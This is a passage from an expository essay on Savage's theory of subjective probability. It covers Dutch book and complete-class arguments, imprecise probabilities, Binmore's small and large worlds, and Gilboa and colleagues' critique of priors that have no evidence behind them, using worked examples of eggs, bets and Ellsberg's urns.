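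This argument shows that a person's choice can favour some possibilities over others even if she never meant it to, but it does not show that she has a probability. A cook who uses the saucer because it seems safe behaves exactly like one who has settled on p = 0.5, or on p = 0.8. Two choices together may even fit no single probability. Suppose a woman refuses to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also refuses to sell the same ticket for 60 cents. If she were maximizing expected winnings, the first refusal would put her probability of rain at 0.4 or less and the second at 0.6 or more. To show that she has made a mistake, a defender of the theory needs a reason why both choices must fit a single probability.

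### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the man loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If he would instead sell each ticket for 40 cents, the bookmaker buys both for 80 cents and collects $1, and the man again loses 20 cents. He avoids a sure loss only if his prices for the two tickets add up to $1.

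Ramsey and de Finetti proved a general theorem. Let q(A) be the price at which a person will either buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. Then

no finite combination of bets at these prices loses for certain if and only if q is a finitely additive probability.

The first half of the proof is to construct a losing combination for each way of breaking the rules of probability. Suppose that snow and rain cannot happen together, and that a man prices rain at 0.3, snow at 0.2 and "rain or snow" at 0.6. The bookmaker sells him the combined ticket for 0.6 and buys the two separate tickets from him for a total of 0.5. The payouts cancel, so the man loses 0.1 whatever the weather. Similar bets exploit a negative price, or a price other than 1 for something certain. For the second half, suppose that q is a probability. The expected gain under q from any ticket at its price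 is zero, and so is the expected gain from any combination of tickets. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain, so none exists.

Pawitan and Lee point out that, besides small stakes, this betting game requires the person to have an exact price in mind and not to care whether he buys or sells at that price. Critics have objected most to this indifference. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist whose 1962 doctoral thesis Zappia describes, saw no reason why a person should always be willing to take either side of a bet at the same price.

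The English statistician Cedric Smith had worked out in 1961 what happens without that assumption. In his example, a person offers odds of 2 to 1 on sun and 1 to 4 on rain, where the day must bring one or the other. She will therefore pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is sunny, and up to 20 cents for one that pays $1 if it rains. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects 87 cents and has to pay out a dollar. Buying the rain ticket for 20 cents is equivalent to selling the sun ticket for 80, so she will neither buy nor sell the sun ticket at prices between 67 and 80 cents. Her prices show only that she considers sun between two and four times as likely as rain. She is safe from a Dutch book as long as at least one probability distribution fits between all her buying and selling prices.

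The Dutch book argument therefore rules out the man's two 60-cent prices but not the woman's refusal to trade at either 40 or 60 cents. A defender can reply that people cannot always decline a bet, as the cook could not. But someone who has to take one side of a bet need not be willing to take the other side at the same price. It is harder to say whether a bookmaker could exploit the woman through a sequence of offers.

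### Wald's complete class theorem

The next argument does not need a bookmaker. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who himself held a frequency view of probability.

Suppose the cook can first test the egg in a glass of water, and the test itself doesn't lower her utility. Good eggs sink nine times in ten and rotten eggs two times in ten. She needs a decision rule, which specifies what to do if the egg sinks and if it floats. The table gives the average utility of six rules in each state, using the same utilities as before. It also shows the priors for which each rule is best, where a prior is her probability before the test that the egg is good.

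| If it sinks | If it floats | Average utility if good | Average utility if rotten | Best for a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Bowl | 10 | 0 | above 0.98 |
| Bowl | Saucer | 9.9 | 4.8 | from 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Bowl | Throw away | 9.6 | 5.6 | from 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Saucer | Throw away | 8.7 | 6.8 | from 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Throw away | Throw away | 6 | 7 | below 0.07 |
| Saucer | Saucer | 9 | 6 | never |

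The three remaining rules treat floating as a good sign, and for each of them some rule in the table is better in both states. No other single rule is better in both states than always using a saucer, the rule in the last row. But if the cook tosses a fair coin to decide between the third rule and the fourth, her average utility is 9.15 if the egg is good and 6.2 if it is rotten, which is higher than the saucer gives her in either state. She therefore has no reason to always use a saucer, which is also the rule that no prior recommends.

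A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Wald proved that every admissible rule is Bayesian, meaning that it maximizes expected utility for some prior, if there are finitely many states and the set of average utilities that the rules can achieve, including by tossing coins, is bounded and contains its boundary. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules may only be limits of Bayesian ones. According to Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem*, if a rule is neither Bayesian nor a limit of Bayesian rules, some other rule is sometimes better and never worse.

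A graph shows why, at least for two states. We plot each rule as a point, with its utility if the egg is good on one axis and its utility if the egg is rotten on the other. Choosing between rules by tossing coins fills in the straight lines between their points, so the achievable utilities form a region with no dents. An admissible rule lies on the upper right edge, so we can draw a straight line through its point that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the prior.

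In a 1962 letter to Ellsberg, which Zappia prints, de Finetti called maximizing expected utility "not a moral law" but a way to distinguish the rules that have the clearly desirable property of admissibility from those that lack it.

However, Wald's theorem does not help us choose the prior. Five rules in the table survive, and for every prior from 0 to 1, at least one of them is best. The cook could also choose the third rule by looking at the two columns of utilities, without thinking about priors. We could say afterwards that she acted as if her prior were between 0.57 and 0.73, but she would not have used a prior to decide. In his London lecture, Savage observed that the followers of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, then the dominant school in statistics, chose among rules in much this way and openly called the choice subjective. He argued that a subjective probability would make the choice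 easier and more systematic. This claim about convenience may be true, but Wald's theorem does not establish it.

### Finding and repairing inconsistencies

Savage thought the theory was also useful for finding mistakes. In one of his examples, a person considers all 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads is more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because six of the sequences contain four or five heads and eight begin with two heads. Savage expected most people to keep the first opinion and drop the second. He quoted de Finetti's view that the rules of probability are useful because they let us replace a judgement we can hardly make directly with easier ones.

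Savage used the sure-thing principle this way on his own response to Allais's four bets. Once he saw that only the first eleven tickets mattered, both choices depended on whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would rather have the gift, so he reversed his preference between bets III and IV.

He compared his first response to a mistake that doesn't involve uncertainty. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the buyer is inclined to take the radio because the extra cost seems negligible. Then the buyer realizes that he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in a car he already owned.

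The comparison explains how a preference can be a mistake even though it is a matter of taste. But it works only for a person who, on reflection, agrees that both descriptions of the choice should lead to the same answer. Savage accepted this limit. He imagined a critic who made few errors in logic but broke the axioms because they offended his taste, and admitted he could not really refute such a person. Savage could only report his own discomfort at breaking them. He also wrote that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

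By Savage's own test, the principle depends on what people conclude when they think carefully. Ellsberg reported in 1961 that some careful people kept violating the axioms when he offered them bets on urns containing coloured balls in unknown proportions. He named Savage, whom he had tested in February 1958, as one of them. Zappia found no denial in Savage's publications or surviving letters. If Ellsberg was right, Savage broke his own axioms even after deliberating, yet he did not give them up.

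### The charge of false precision

Another objection is that stating a single probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence does not seem to favour 0.44 over 0.21 or 0.78 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Carr quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Carr also quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote that precise probabilities commit a person to "extremely definite beliefs" that the evidence may not come close to supporting.

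Defenders of subjective probability can answer that the number is meant to describe your disposition to choose, not the evidence. If your probability that toothpaste comes out next is 0.44, you would pay up to 44 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does. You can do so without thinking that the jellyfish made 0.44 the correct figure.

Savage gave an example in which two people assign the same probability on very different evidence. A man may be sure that a penny has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the first toss even though he believes it is a trick coin that always lands the same way, because he doesn't know which way. Someone with an ordinary penny would also say 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the owner of the ordinary penny still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, while the man with the trick coin gives it a probability of 1. A third person, who began by thinking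 every possible bias equally likely, would now say 2/3.

So a person's probabilities can express how little she knows, if we look at how they would change. But Joyce also objected that precise probabilities commit people to "very specific inductive policies". The move to 2/3 is an example, since somebody who knows nothing about the coin has no more reason to move to 2/3 after one head than to 0.6 or 0.7. The appeal to dispositions also does not apply to people who lack them. A woman who would buy the toothpaste ticket at 20 cents or less, sell it at 80 cents or more, and do nothing in between has no disposition to trade at 44 cents.

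Carr argues that using a range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead would be as arbitrary at its edges as using a single number. Nothing about the toothpaste and the jellyfish supports an upper limit of 0.8 rather than 0.80001. If both limits are permissible, then a defender of single numbers can equally say that 0.44 and 0.45 are both permissible, and the original complaint against single numbers disappears. The permissible ranges would also need a boundary separating them from the others, and nothing in the evidence fixes that either. Carr proposes instead that unclear evidence should make a person uncertain about which precise probability to have.

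Savage had considered a similar idea, giving probabilities to statements about probabilities. Max Woodbury pointed out to him that the possible probabilities can be averaged. If someone thinks it equally likely that his probability for an event should be 0.2 or 0.8, the average is 0.5, which is again a single number. Savage concluded that the idea gained nothing. Someone defending single numbers may accept the 0.5, but it does not express the indecision that prompted the idea.

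Carr's argument is strong against those who hold that poor evidence *requires* a range of probabilities, but weaker against the woman with the two prices. If a single probability can merely describe how a person is disposed to choose, so can a pair of prices, and she need not claim that the evidence determined them.

### Savage's worry about vague probabilities

In the lecture that he and colleagues published, Savage admitted that people's dispositions are vague and counted this among the "serious defects" of subjective probability. But he thought statisticians should not give up odds because of it. You may find it hard to say what odds you would offer that the moon is thickly covered with fine dust, but you may also find it hard to say at what price you would sell your car, and economists do not give up the concept of price for that reason.

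Savage's letters, which Zappia examined in the archives at Yale, show more doubt. In September 1961, when he and de Finetti were drafting a paper together, Savage objected that the draft seemed to suggest that enough effort could always make a probability precise. In his experience, he could state the probability of many serious events, such as total war in the near future, only very roughly. In the finished paper, they compared an undecided person to a group whose members have different probabilities and must decide together.

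Savage was not yet ready to replace single-number probabilities. In February 1962 he complained to de Finetti that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness" they were meant to reduce, since a person then has two numbers to be unsure about. In the same letter he agreed that exploring sets of acceptable probabilities would be useful. The following year he told the economist William Fellner, another critic, that he found some of his own assumptions unsatisfactory. In practice he made more realistic ones, but he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them. He trusted that he would recognize a better system if one came along.

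In an April 1964 letter to de Finetti, Savage went further and called a claim in their joint paper "somewhat exaggerated", though he hoped he was wrong. The paper had repeatedly stated that anyone who does not act on some prior exposes himself to unnecessary loss, which is the lesson defenders of the theory usually draw from the Dutch book and Wald's theorem. Savage wanted a derivation of subjective probability as rigorous as the one in his book but "substantially more convincing".

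Zappia attributes Savage's reluctance to change the theory to caution about method, since neither Ellsberg nor Fellner could give him a rival set of axioms. Savage died in 1971. The 1972 edition of his book has a new footnote about replacing a person's single probability with a set of them, which Savage calls a "tempting" way to represent unsure opinions. The footnote cites papers by Smith, I. J. Good and Arthur Dempster.

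## Savage and Binmore on small and large worlds

Savage restricts his theory to small worlds in a few pages of *The Foundations of Statistics*. He came to the subject by treating a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan, so that the cook's plan may include having toast if the omelette fails. In *サヴェジ基礎論における術語worldについて(1)*, the first part of a Japanese commentary on the book, Sono (園, 1993) points out that this addition raises new questions, such as whether there is any bread in the house. If the plan is to go to a restaurant instead, the cook must ask when it opens and who will pay. Each question divides the states again, and if she pursues them all, she ends up planning the rest of her life.

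### The two proverbs

Savage summed up this way of deciding in the proverb "Look before you leap", and its opposite in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He saw some truth in both. People should look ahead when doing so takes little effort, but countless possible decisions would take too much effort to study unless they actually arise.

Taken to its logical extreme, the first proverb requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in the smallest detail, and settle on one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being can do anything remotely like it, not because the person might later regret her choice. He thought we could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, however narrowly we limited the states and acts.

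Savage called the look-first principle "preposterous if carried to extremes", yet he kept it as the proper subject of his book. He argued that someone who crosses her bridges as she comes to them also looks before she leaps, but in a world that she has made small enough to look over. For example, she might decide what to do with one egg without considering the rest of her life. Savage could give no rule for choosing a small world and doubted that anyone could state a complete and precise one, but he thought that people had plenty of practice at choosing and mostly agreed about how to do it.

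Binmore reports that Savage dismissed any use of the theory outside a small world as "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". This is close to what Savage wrote, since applying the theory to everything would amount to planning a whole life at once. But Savage's complaint was that people can't work everything out. Nothing in the passage suggests that the axioms would be wrong for someone who could.

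### The grand decision

In a later chapter, Savage admitted that his whole argument so far had relied on "an extreme idealization", in which a person makes only one decision in her life, namely how to live. He called this the grand decision, and the full set of states that bear on it the grand world. He found the idea stimulating but highly unrealistic, and said he was discussing it "tongue in cheek". Still, he thought his theory could claim to be realistic only if some everyday decisions reproduce the grand decision in miniature.

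Sono (園, 2020), in *サヴェジ基礎論及び用心*, concludes that Savage's real subject was the grand world and that the preferences he wanted to describe are not confined to small worlds. Binmore reads Savage in almost the opposite way. Savage's text supports Sono's view of where the theory holds in principle, but Binmore's view of where anyone can use it.

Savage explained how the two kinds of world are related with the example of Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. Jones seems to be choosing among three certain outcomes, but the convertible is fragile and will be worth having only if he gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. He would not want either car if he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money, and would be glad of either if he feared high inflation. Owning the convertible is therefore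 a consequence in Jones's small world but an act in the grand world, because what it brings him depends on things he has left out.

Savage doubted that dividing the problem further would ever reach a final level. In a letter to Robert Aumann, quoted by Modica (1991) in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, he conceded that the consequences he had described were not "ultimate" and added that an ultimate analysis probably did not exist.

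### When a small world mirrors the large one

Savage called a small world a microcosm if a person's preferences in it obey the seven axioms and the probabilities and utilities we infer from them equal the ones she has in the grand world. If her preferences obey the axioms but these probabilities and utilities may not match those in the grand world, he called it a pseudo-microcosm.

The utilities always match, which Savage found somewhat surprising, but the probabilities may not. Let B be an event in the small world, let P(B) be its probability in the grand world, and let g and h be two prizes, of which h is better. Then the probability that her bets in the small world reveal is

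Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where E(h − g) is the average amount by which h is better than g, in grand-world utility, and E(h − g | B) is the same average over only those states in which B happens. If the prizes matter more than usual when B happens, her bets make B look more likely than she thinks it is.

Suppose Jones thinks he is as likely to get his vacation as not. He enters a raffle in which he can win nothing, or the use of a convertible for ten, twenty or thirty days. Each day with the car is worth three units of utility to him if he gets the vacation and one unit if he does not. The table shows three tickets for ten days' use of the car.

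| Ticket | Utility with vacation | Utility without | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if he gets the vacation | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Wins if he does not | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wins with chance q on a roulette wheel | 30q | 10q | 20q |

Jones is indifferent between the vacation ticket and the roulette ticket when q is 3/4, and between the no-vacation ticket and the roulette ticket when q is 1/4. The two figures add up to one, and they would be the same for twenty or thirty days. If we let him bet on enough spins of the wheel to satisfy P6, his preferences obey every axiom. Savage's theorem then gives the vacation a probability of 3/4, although he thinks it is 1/2.

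An onlooker who trusts the 3/4 will wrongly expect Jones to pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if he gets the vacation. If a dollar is worth the same to him either way, he will pay only $50. If money were added to the list of prizes, Jones would violate P4, because he would rather bet on the vacation than against it when the prize is days of driving but would be indifferent when the prize is money. So the axioms can hold despite the error only as long as every prize gains value in the same proportion. Savage's own example is more abstract but has the same structure. Its grand-world states are the points of a square, and its small-world states are vertical lines across the square.

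For the probabilities to match, the following must hold for every pair of prizes and every event B that has a positive probability:

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

This means the average difference in value between two prizes must be the same whichever event happens. Savage thought people can often be confident of this. The number someone draws from a lottery drum, for example, ordinarily has no effect on how much she wants a car. But to verify the condition in general, she would need to know how each prize would turn out over her whole life. Savage called the condition "unsatisfactory" because nobody could check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He felt people were unlikely to be fooled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

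Modica responded by dropping the requirement that a small world mirror the grand one. In Savage's theory, a consequence is no different from an act that brings it in every state. Modica's decision maker does distinguish them, because she suspects that her list of states has left something out. She would rather have a good job than choose an act that seems certain to bring it. Her preference is reversed for a bad consequence, since something she has overlooked might save her from it. Suppose a job is worth 10 units more than some neutral consequence, and the act that seems certain to bring it is worth only 8 more. Modica interprets the ratio, 0.8, as a measure of her trust in her own model. She can therefore express doubt about her list without naming what is missing from it, but the theory doesn't determine how large that doubt should be.

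### Binmore's argument

Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, uses Savage's proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. In his 2009 book *Rational Decisions* and his 2017 article, he explains why he thinks the theory should be confined to small worlds.

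Binmore begins by pointing out that the axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another, and that consistent beliefs can be wildly inaccurate. He adds that consistency is not always worth what we would give up to get it. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

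Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, gives a reason to value consistency even between separate problems. Statisticians often test a hypothesis with a fixed chance, such as 5%, of rejecting it if it is true, whatever the sample size. Suppose a scientist is equally likely to end up with a small sample or one four times as large. The only rival hypothesis predicts an average that differs from the tested hypothesis's by two standard errors in the small sample and four in the large one. If she uses 5% for both samples and the rival is true, she will miss it 36.1% of the time with the small sample and 0.9% with the large one, an average of 18.5%. If she instead uses 9% for the small sample and 1% for the large one, her false rejections still average 5%, but her misses fall to 15.1%. Lindley argues that she can be sure of avoiding such unnecessary errors only by giving the two kinds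 of error the same relative weight in both experiments, as a Bayesian would.

So inconsistency can be harmful. But Lindley's scientist knows both hypotheses and both sample sizes in advance, and she has a better procedure. Physicists who use two conflicting theories would gladly switch to a consistent one that predicted as well, but they do not have one yet.

According to Binmore, consistency is valuable when a person reaches it by examining and revising her judgements. He quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 summary of Savage's views, in which a person makes snap judgements, checks whether they are consistent, then revises and rechecks them until she arrives at a genuine prior. In Binmore's version, she imagines every possible course of future events and asks what she would believe after each. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, taking account of how confident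 she is in each, until they are consistent.

Suppose the cook feels that the sixth egg has a 0.7 chance of being good. A neighbour has eaten eggs from the same carton, and the cook thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the neighbour would call them fresh. If the neighbour said "fresh", the cook would put the chance that her own egg is good at 0.95, and otherwise at 0.3. These judgements conflict, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, not 0.7. She could raise the 0.7 to 0.82, or keep it and lower her estimate that the neighbour will say "fresh" to about 0.62. If she trusts her judgement about the neighbour more than her first feeling about the egg, she will choose 0.82 as her prior, having reached it by thinking about what she would believe after hearing from the neighbour.

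Bayesians usually describe the process in the opposite order. They start with a prior and calculate later beliefs by Bayes' rule, which relies on this definition of the probability of E once we learn F:

P(E given F) = P(E and F) / P(F)

The definition is easy to justify for frequencies. In 600 rolls of a fair die, about 300 will be odd, and about 200 of those will be a one or a three. So the probability of rolling three or less, given an odd number, is 2/3. Savage relied on the sure-thing principle to justify the definition for subjective probabilities. The principle lets a person's present preferences determine what she would prefer given F. Binmore accepts this for someone who has thought through what F would mean. Bayes' rule is then a bookkeeping device that saves her from remembering every conclusion she reached.

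In a large world she cannot finish this work. Her time is limited, so she will think hardest about the events she considers likely and neglect those on the edge of possibility. Binmore's main example of a neglected event is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. When such an event occurs, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may reverse her earlier opinion about which of two events is more likely. That reversal would be irrational if she had examined everything beforehand. Because she has not, Binmore concludes that Bayes' rule is no longer justified in her case. He does not think more effort would solve the problem. For example, nobody blames Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up.

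Binmore believes that Savage had this process of adjustment in mind when he wrote "utterly ridiculous". Savage's passage is about choosing a policy for life and does not mention adjusting one's beliefs to imagined evidence. Savage did recommend checking opinions against one another, so the idea fits his approach, but the argument is largely Binmore's own.

It is also a stronger argument than his comparison of Bayesians to flat-earthers. In a field, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, as Euclid's axioms imply. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Geometers therefore use different axioms for the surface of a globe. The comparison shows that axioms can work well in one setting and fail in another, but not that Savage's axioms fail in large worlds,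 because a surveyor can measure the angles of a triangle and Binmore has no comparable measurement for decisions.

### What Binmore leaves standing

Binmore wants Bayesians to give up only the claim that theirs is the one rational way to decide in every situation. He considers the theory at least as good a modelling tool as any other. He does not object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar problems, since he regards that record as an imperfect substitute for adjustment. He has also proposed a rule for forming beliefs about events a person has only just noticed, and has run experiments on how people bet when they do not know the odds.

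Binmore also exempts game theory, because he thinks a game is a small world almost by definition. This is awkward, since Savage used chess as an example of a problem too big to look over. The rules of chess determine every possible position, so a player could in principle list them all, but she could never examine them all, which makes chess a large world by Binmore's own 2007 definition. A chess player who overlooks a strong reply has failed to consider something on her list, and more thought might have found it, whereas relativity was not on anybody's list in Newton's time.

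### Shafer's analogy with a game of chance

In the revised account that Shafer (1986) gives in *Savage Revisited*, people construct their probabilities, preferences and even their small worlds. He does not divide problems into those where the theory applies and those where it does not. He also rejects the defence that experiments cannot count against a standard, because Savage's case for the standard depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

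An expected utility analysis is then an argument by analogy between the person's problem and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is close for an insurer who covers ten thousand similar houses against fire, since she has something like known odds and plays many times. It is looser for Jones, who buys one car and does not know what the next few years will bring. Shafer holds that such an argument may or may not be convincing, and that a different kind of argument is sometimes better.

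On this view, a person who declines to give a probability need not be irrational, because she may find the comparison with gambling unhelpful. But Shafer's standard relies on judgement, much as Savage's choice of a small world did. It could also miss the kind of fault Lindley worried about, because each of the scientist's two tests looks reasonable by itself and the waste appears only when we consider them together.

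### An ideal that nobody can reach

A Bayesian can accept everything Savage and Binmore say about human limits and still treat the theory as an ideal. Lindley agrees that probabilities are hard to assess and calls this the most important objection to his view. He treats the difficulty as a problem of measurement, which does not show that the probabilities don't exist, and he thinks even specialists in probability have not seriously studied it.

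In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son Sam defends small-world models on practical grounds. He is responding to *Radical Uncertainty*, in which John Kay and Mervyn King complain that economists have pushed his father's theory beyond its intended limits. He agrees that it is naive to model large worlds in the same way as small ones, but he thinks that simple models teach people how uncertainty works, just as a paper aeroplane teaches more about flight than a plastic-brick airliner that looks right but cannot fly. His role model is William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense with a doctorate in mathematics. When asked whether he had ever built a mathematical model to solve a problem at the Pentagon, Perry said that there had never been enough time or data, but that his training made him think differently. Perry's answer is a good reason to learn probability, but it does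 not suggest that he had a probability for everything, and Binmore could accept all of this.

Chess provides a better defence of the ideal, because it shows that a standard can be useful even when it is far out of reach. In any position there is at least one best move, even if nobody can work out which it is. A player who looks six moves ahead is attempting a small part of the complete analysis, and we can understand what doing more of it would mean.

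The defence is weaker when nobody can list the states, because there may be no complete analysis to approach. Savage considered using the entire history of the universe, past and future, as a single world for every problem, but he objected that the idea was vague and suspected that no one could make it precise without losing its generality. Sono (園, 2000), in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, observes that Savage introduced the grand world with the words "as always" and avoided defining it formally. A chess player who examines another hundred positions knows that she has covered more of the game, but someone who adds another state to her list of what might happen in the next financial crisis cannot tell how much is still missing.

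## The objection that a prior needs evidence and that states are constructed

Even someone who can list the possibilities may have no idea how likely they are. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that violating Savage's axioms can then be more rational than making up a probability to satisfy them. They also argue that the axioms are less compelling when the problem does not specify the states and a theorist has to construct them.

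### Cydophines and abordites

Suppose your university advertises a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", and you have never seen either word. They might name enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language or objects in algebra. Savage's axioms require you to have a probability that all cydophines are abordites.

The probability you give to all cydophines being abordites can depend on how you divide up the question, even if you learn nothing new about cydophines. If you treat "yes" and "no" as equally likely, it is 1/2. But the two classes could be related in at least four ways. Every cydophine could be an abordite, every abordite could be a cydophine, nothing could be both, or being one might neither imply nor exclude being the other. If you treat these four as equally likely, the probability falls to 1/4. If you instead suppose there are three kinds of cydophine, and give each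 kind an independent 50–50 chance of being abordites, the probability that they all are is 1/8.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that none of these numbers is inconsistent, but they consider it irrational to choose one arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

*Rationality of Belief*, a companion paper by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), describes two cases in which equal probabilities are reasonable. One is physical symmetry, as with the two sides of a coin. In the other, equal probabilities emerge as we divide the possibilities more and more finely. If a roulette wheel has very many narrow slots, alternately red and black, almost any smooth probability distribution over where the ball will stop gives each colour a probability close to 1/2. Neither condition holds for the question of whether a war will break out. A Martian who knew nothing about Earth would have no good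 reason to say 50%. People on Earth know too much about war and peace to treat them as symmetrical, but too little to estimate a probability from past frequencies. The three economists think most economic decisions are like this.

### Consistency and justification

A graduate student is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 1, so when he fails his exams and applies the rule, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognize his ideas. He can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and colleagues call him delusional. Their opponents Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who criticize the literature on ambiguity aversion, grant in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

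A rational person should at least avoid beliefs that conflict with the evidence, as the student's does. Gilboa and colleagues also describe a higher standard: holding only beliefs that data and reasoning support. Assigning a probability of 72.3% to the claim that cydophines are abordites doesn't conflict with any evidence, but it fails the higher standard because nothing supports it.

A Bayesian could reply that, as with Savage's trick penny, the evidence behind a person's probability shows in how she would revise it. The companion paper answers that to represent this evidence, she must include it in the description of the states, and then she needs a prior over this larger set. Economists often extend the states to describe everything that could ever matter, including all the evidence anyone might gather. A prior over those states represents what she believed before she had any evidence,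 so no evidence can help her choose it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a prior over everything. It matters much less to a cook who has cracked thousands of eggs. The three economists do not object to probabilities over a limited set of states, especially one that people have met in similar problems.

### The vaccine decision

A public health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can also cause deaths, and nobody knows the probability of either kind of death. So many babies are involved that some will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. Yet she must decide, since leaving the vaccine out is also a decision. They conclude that there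 may be no perfectly rational choice, and that we should ask only whether one choice is more rational than another.

They describe two usual ways for the official to decide. She can follow a default, such as common medical practice, unless she has a good reason not to. Or she can be cautious and choose the option with the least bad worst case.

Following a default and being cautious can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the virus will kill between 20 and 80 babies a year without the vaccine, and that the vaccine would prevent all of those deaths but cause between 10 and 50 others. The ranges overlap, so the evidence does not show which option is better, and an official whose default is to change nothing will not add the vaccine. A cautious official will add it, because the worst case is 50 deaths with the vaccine and 80 without it.

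Both options also have drawbacks. Relying on a default excuses status quo bias, which people generally regard as irrational, and the cautious rule violates the sure-thing principle, P2. The three economists compare the official's position to a moral dilemma. Someone may feel that it is right to give money to a beggar and that equally poor people deserve equal help, but she cannot give to them all. Most people accept a compromise. Savage's axioms resemble the principle of equal treatment because both only require consistency.

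The axiom a person should give up therefore depends on the problem. Someone asked to bet on cydophines can decline to rank the bets, which violates completeness. The party of the US president six years from now affects so many economic decisions that a theory that omits it leaves out too much. In that case, they suggest, one might accept completeness "with a heavy sigh" and relax P2 instead.

### The reply that people must choose

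Defenders of completeness can argue that people have to act, and can treat whatever the official does as her preference. Gilboa and colleagues respond that completeness differs from the other main axioms. If a man has a reason to prefer a swim to a shower and a reason to prefer a shower to a beer, transitivity combines them into a reason to prefer the swim to the beer. P2, P3 and P4 also extend a preference from one pair of acts to another. Completeness only requires him to have a preference between any two acts, without helping him work out what it is.

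The defenders are right that the official must act, whereas someone asked about cydophines can decline to answer. They can also reply to the charge of arbitrariness that evidence too weak to support a probability may also be too weak to support a default or a cautious rule. But, as with the cook and her saucer, it does not follow that the official's choice must rest on a single probability. An official who follows a default can at least explain her decision without claiming to know something she does not.

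Some economists argue instead that evolution or competition will eliminate people who violate the axioms. The companion paper replies that this argument works best for choices people face repeatedly, which are the ones for which experience supplies probabilities. Evolution has plausibly prepared people to judge whether meat is rotten, but less obviously to decide what to do about global warming.

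### Two urns and four states

The argument about constructed states begins with one of Ellsberg's experiments. Urn I contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn II contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A woman chooses an urn and a colour, draws one ball from that urn, and wins $100 if the ball is the colour she chose. Suppose that, like many people, she prefers either bet on urn I to either bet on urn II. No single assignment of probabilities can explain this, because black and red from urn II would each need a probability below 1/2.

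To find out whether she also violates P2, we have to construct states, because the description of the problem does not supply any. Each state specifies the colour that each urn would yield.

| Bet | I black, II black | I black, II red | I red, II black | I red, II red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black from I | win | win | lose | lose |
| Red from I | lose | lose | win | win |
| Black from II | win | lose | win | lose |
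| Red from II | lose | win | lose | win |

In the two middle columns, where the urns yield different colours, "black from I" and "red from II" have the same results, a win and then a loss. Under P2, changing both to a loss and then a win should not affect which she prefers. This change turns "black from I" into "black from II", and "red from II" into "red from I". She prefers "black from I" to "red from II", so under P2 she should also prefer "black from II" to "red from I". But she prefers "red from I", which violates P2.

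Gilboa and colleagues find this demonstration artificial. The decision maker draws from only one urn, so she never learns which of the four states is true, or even whether the urns would have yielded different colours, which is the event the demonstration depends on. In Ellsberg's other experiment, which uses a single urn, the corresponding event is that the ball has a particular colour, which she can observe. The table also allows 2⁴, or 16, acts, one for every way of assigning a win or a loss to the four states. She can choose only four of them, and the twelve she cannot choose include a bet that the two colours would differ.

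An experimenter could make the two-urn states observable by drawing a ball from each urn after the woman has placed her bet and showing her both. He could also sell tickets on whether the colours differ. Nobody can do this for a president deciding whether to go to war or rescue a failing bank, because each state has to describe what would follow from every option, and the president will take only one.

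### How many states and acts there are

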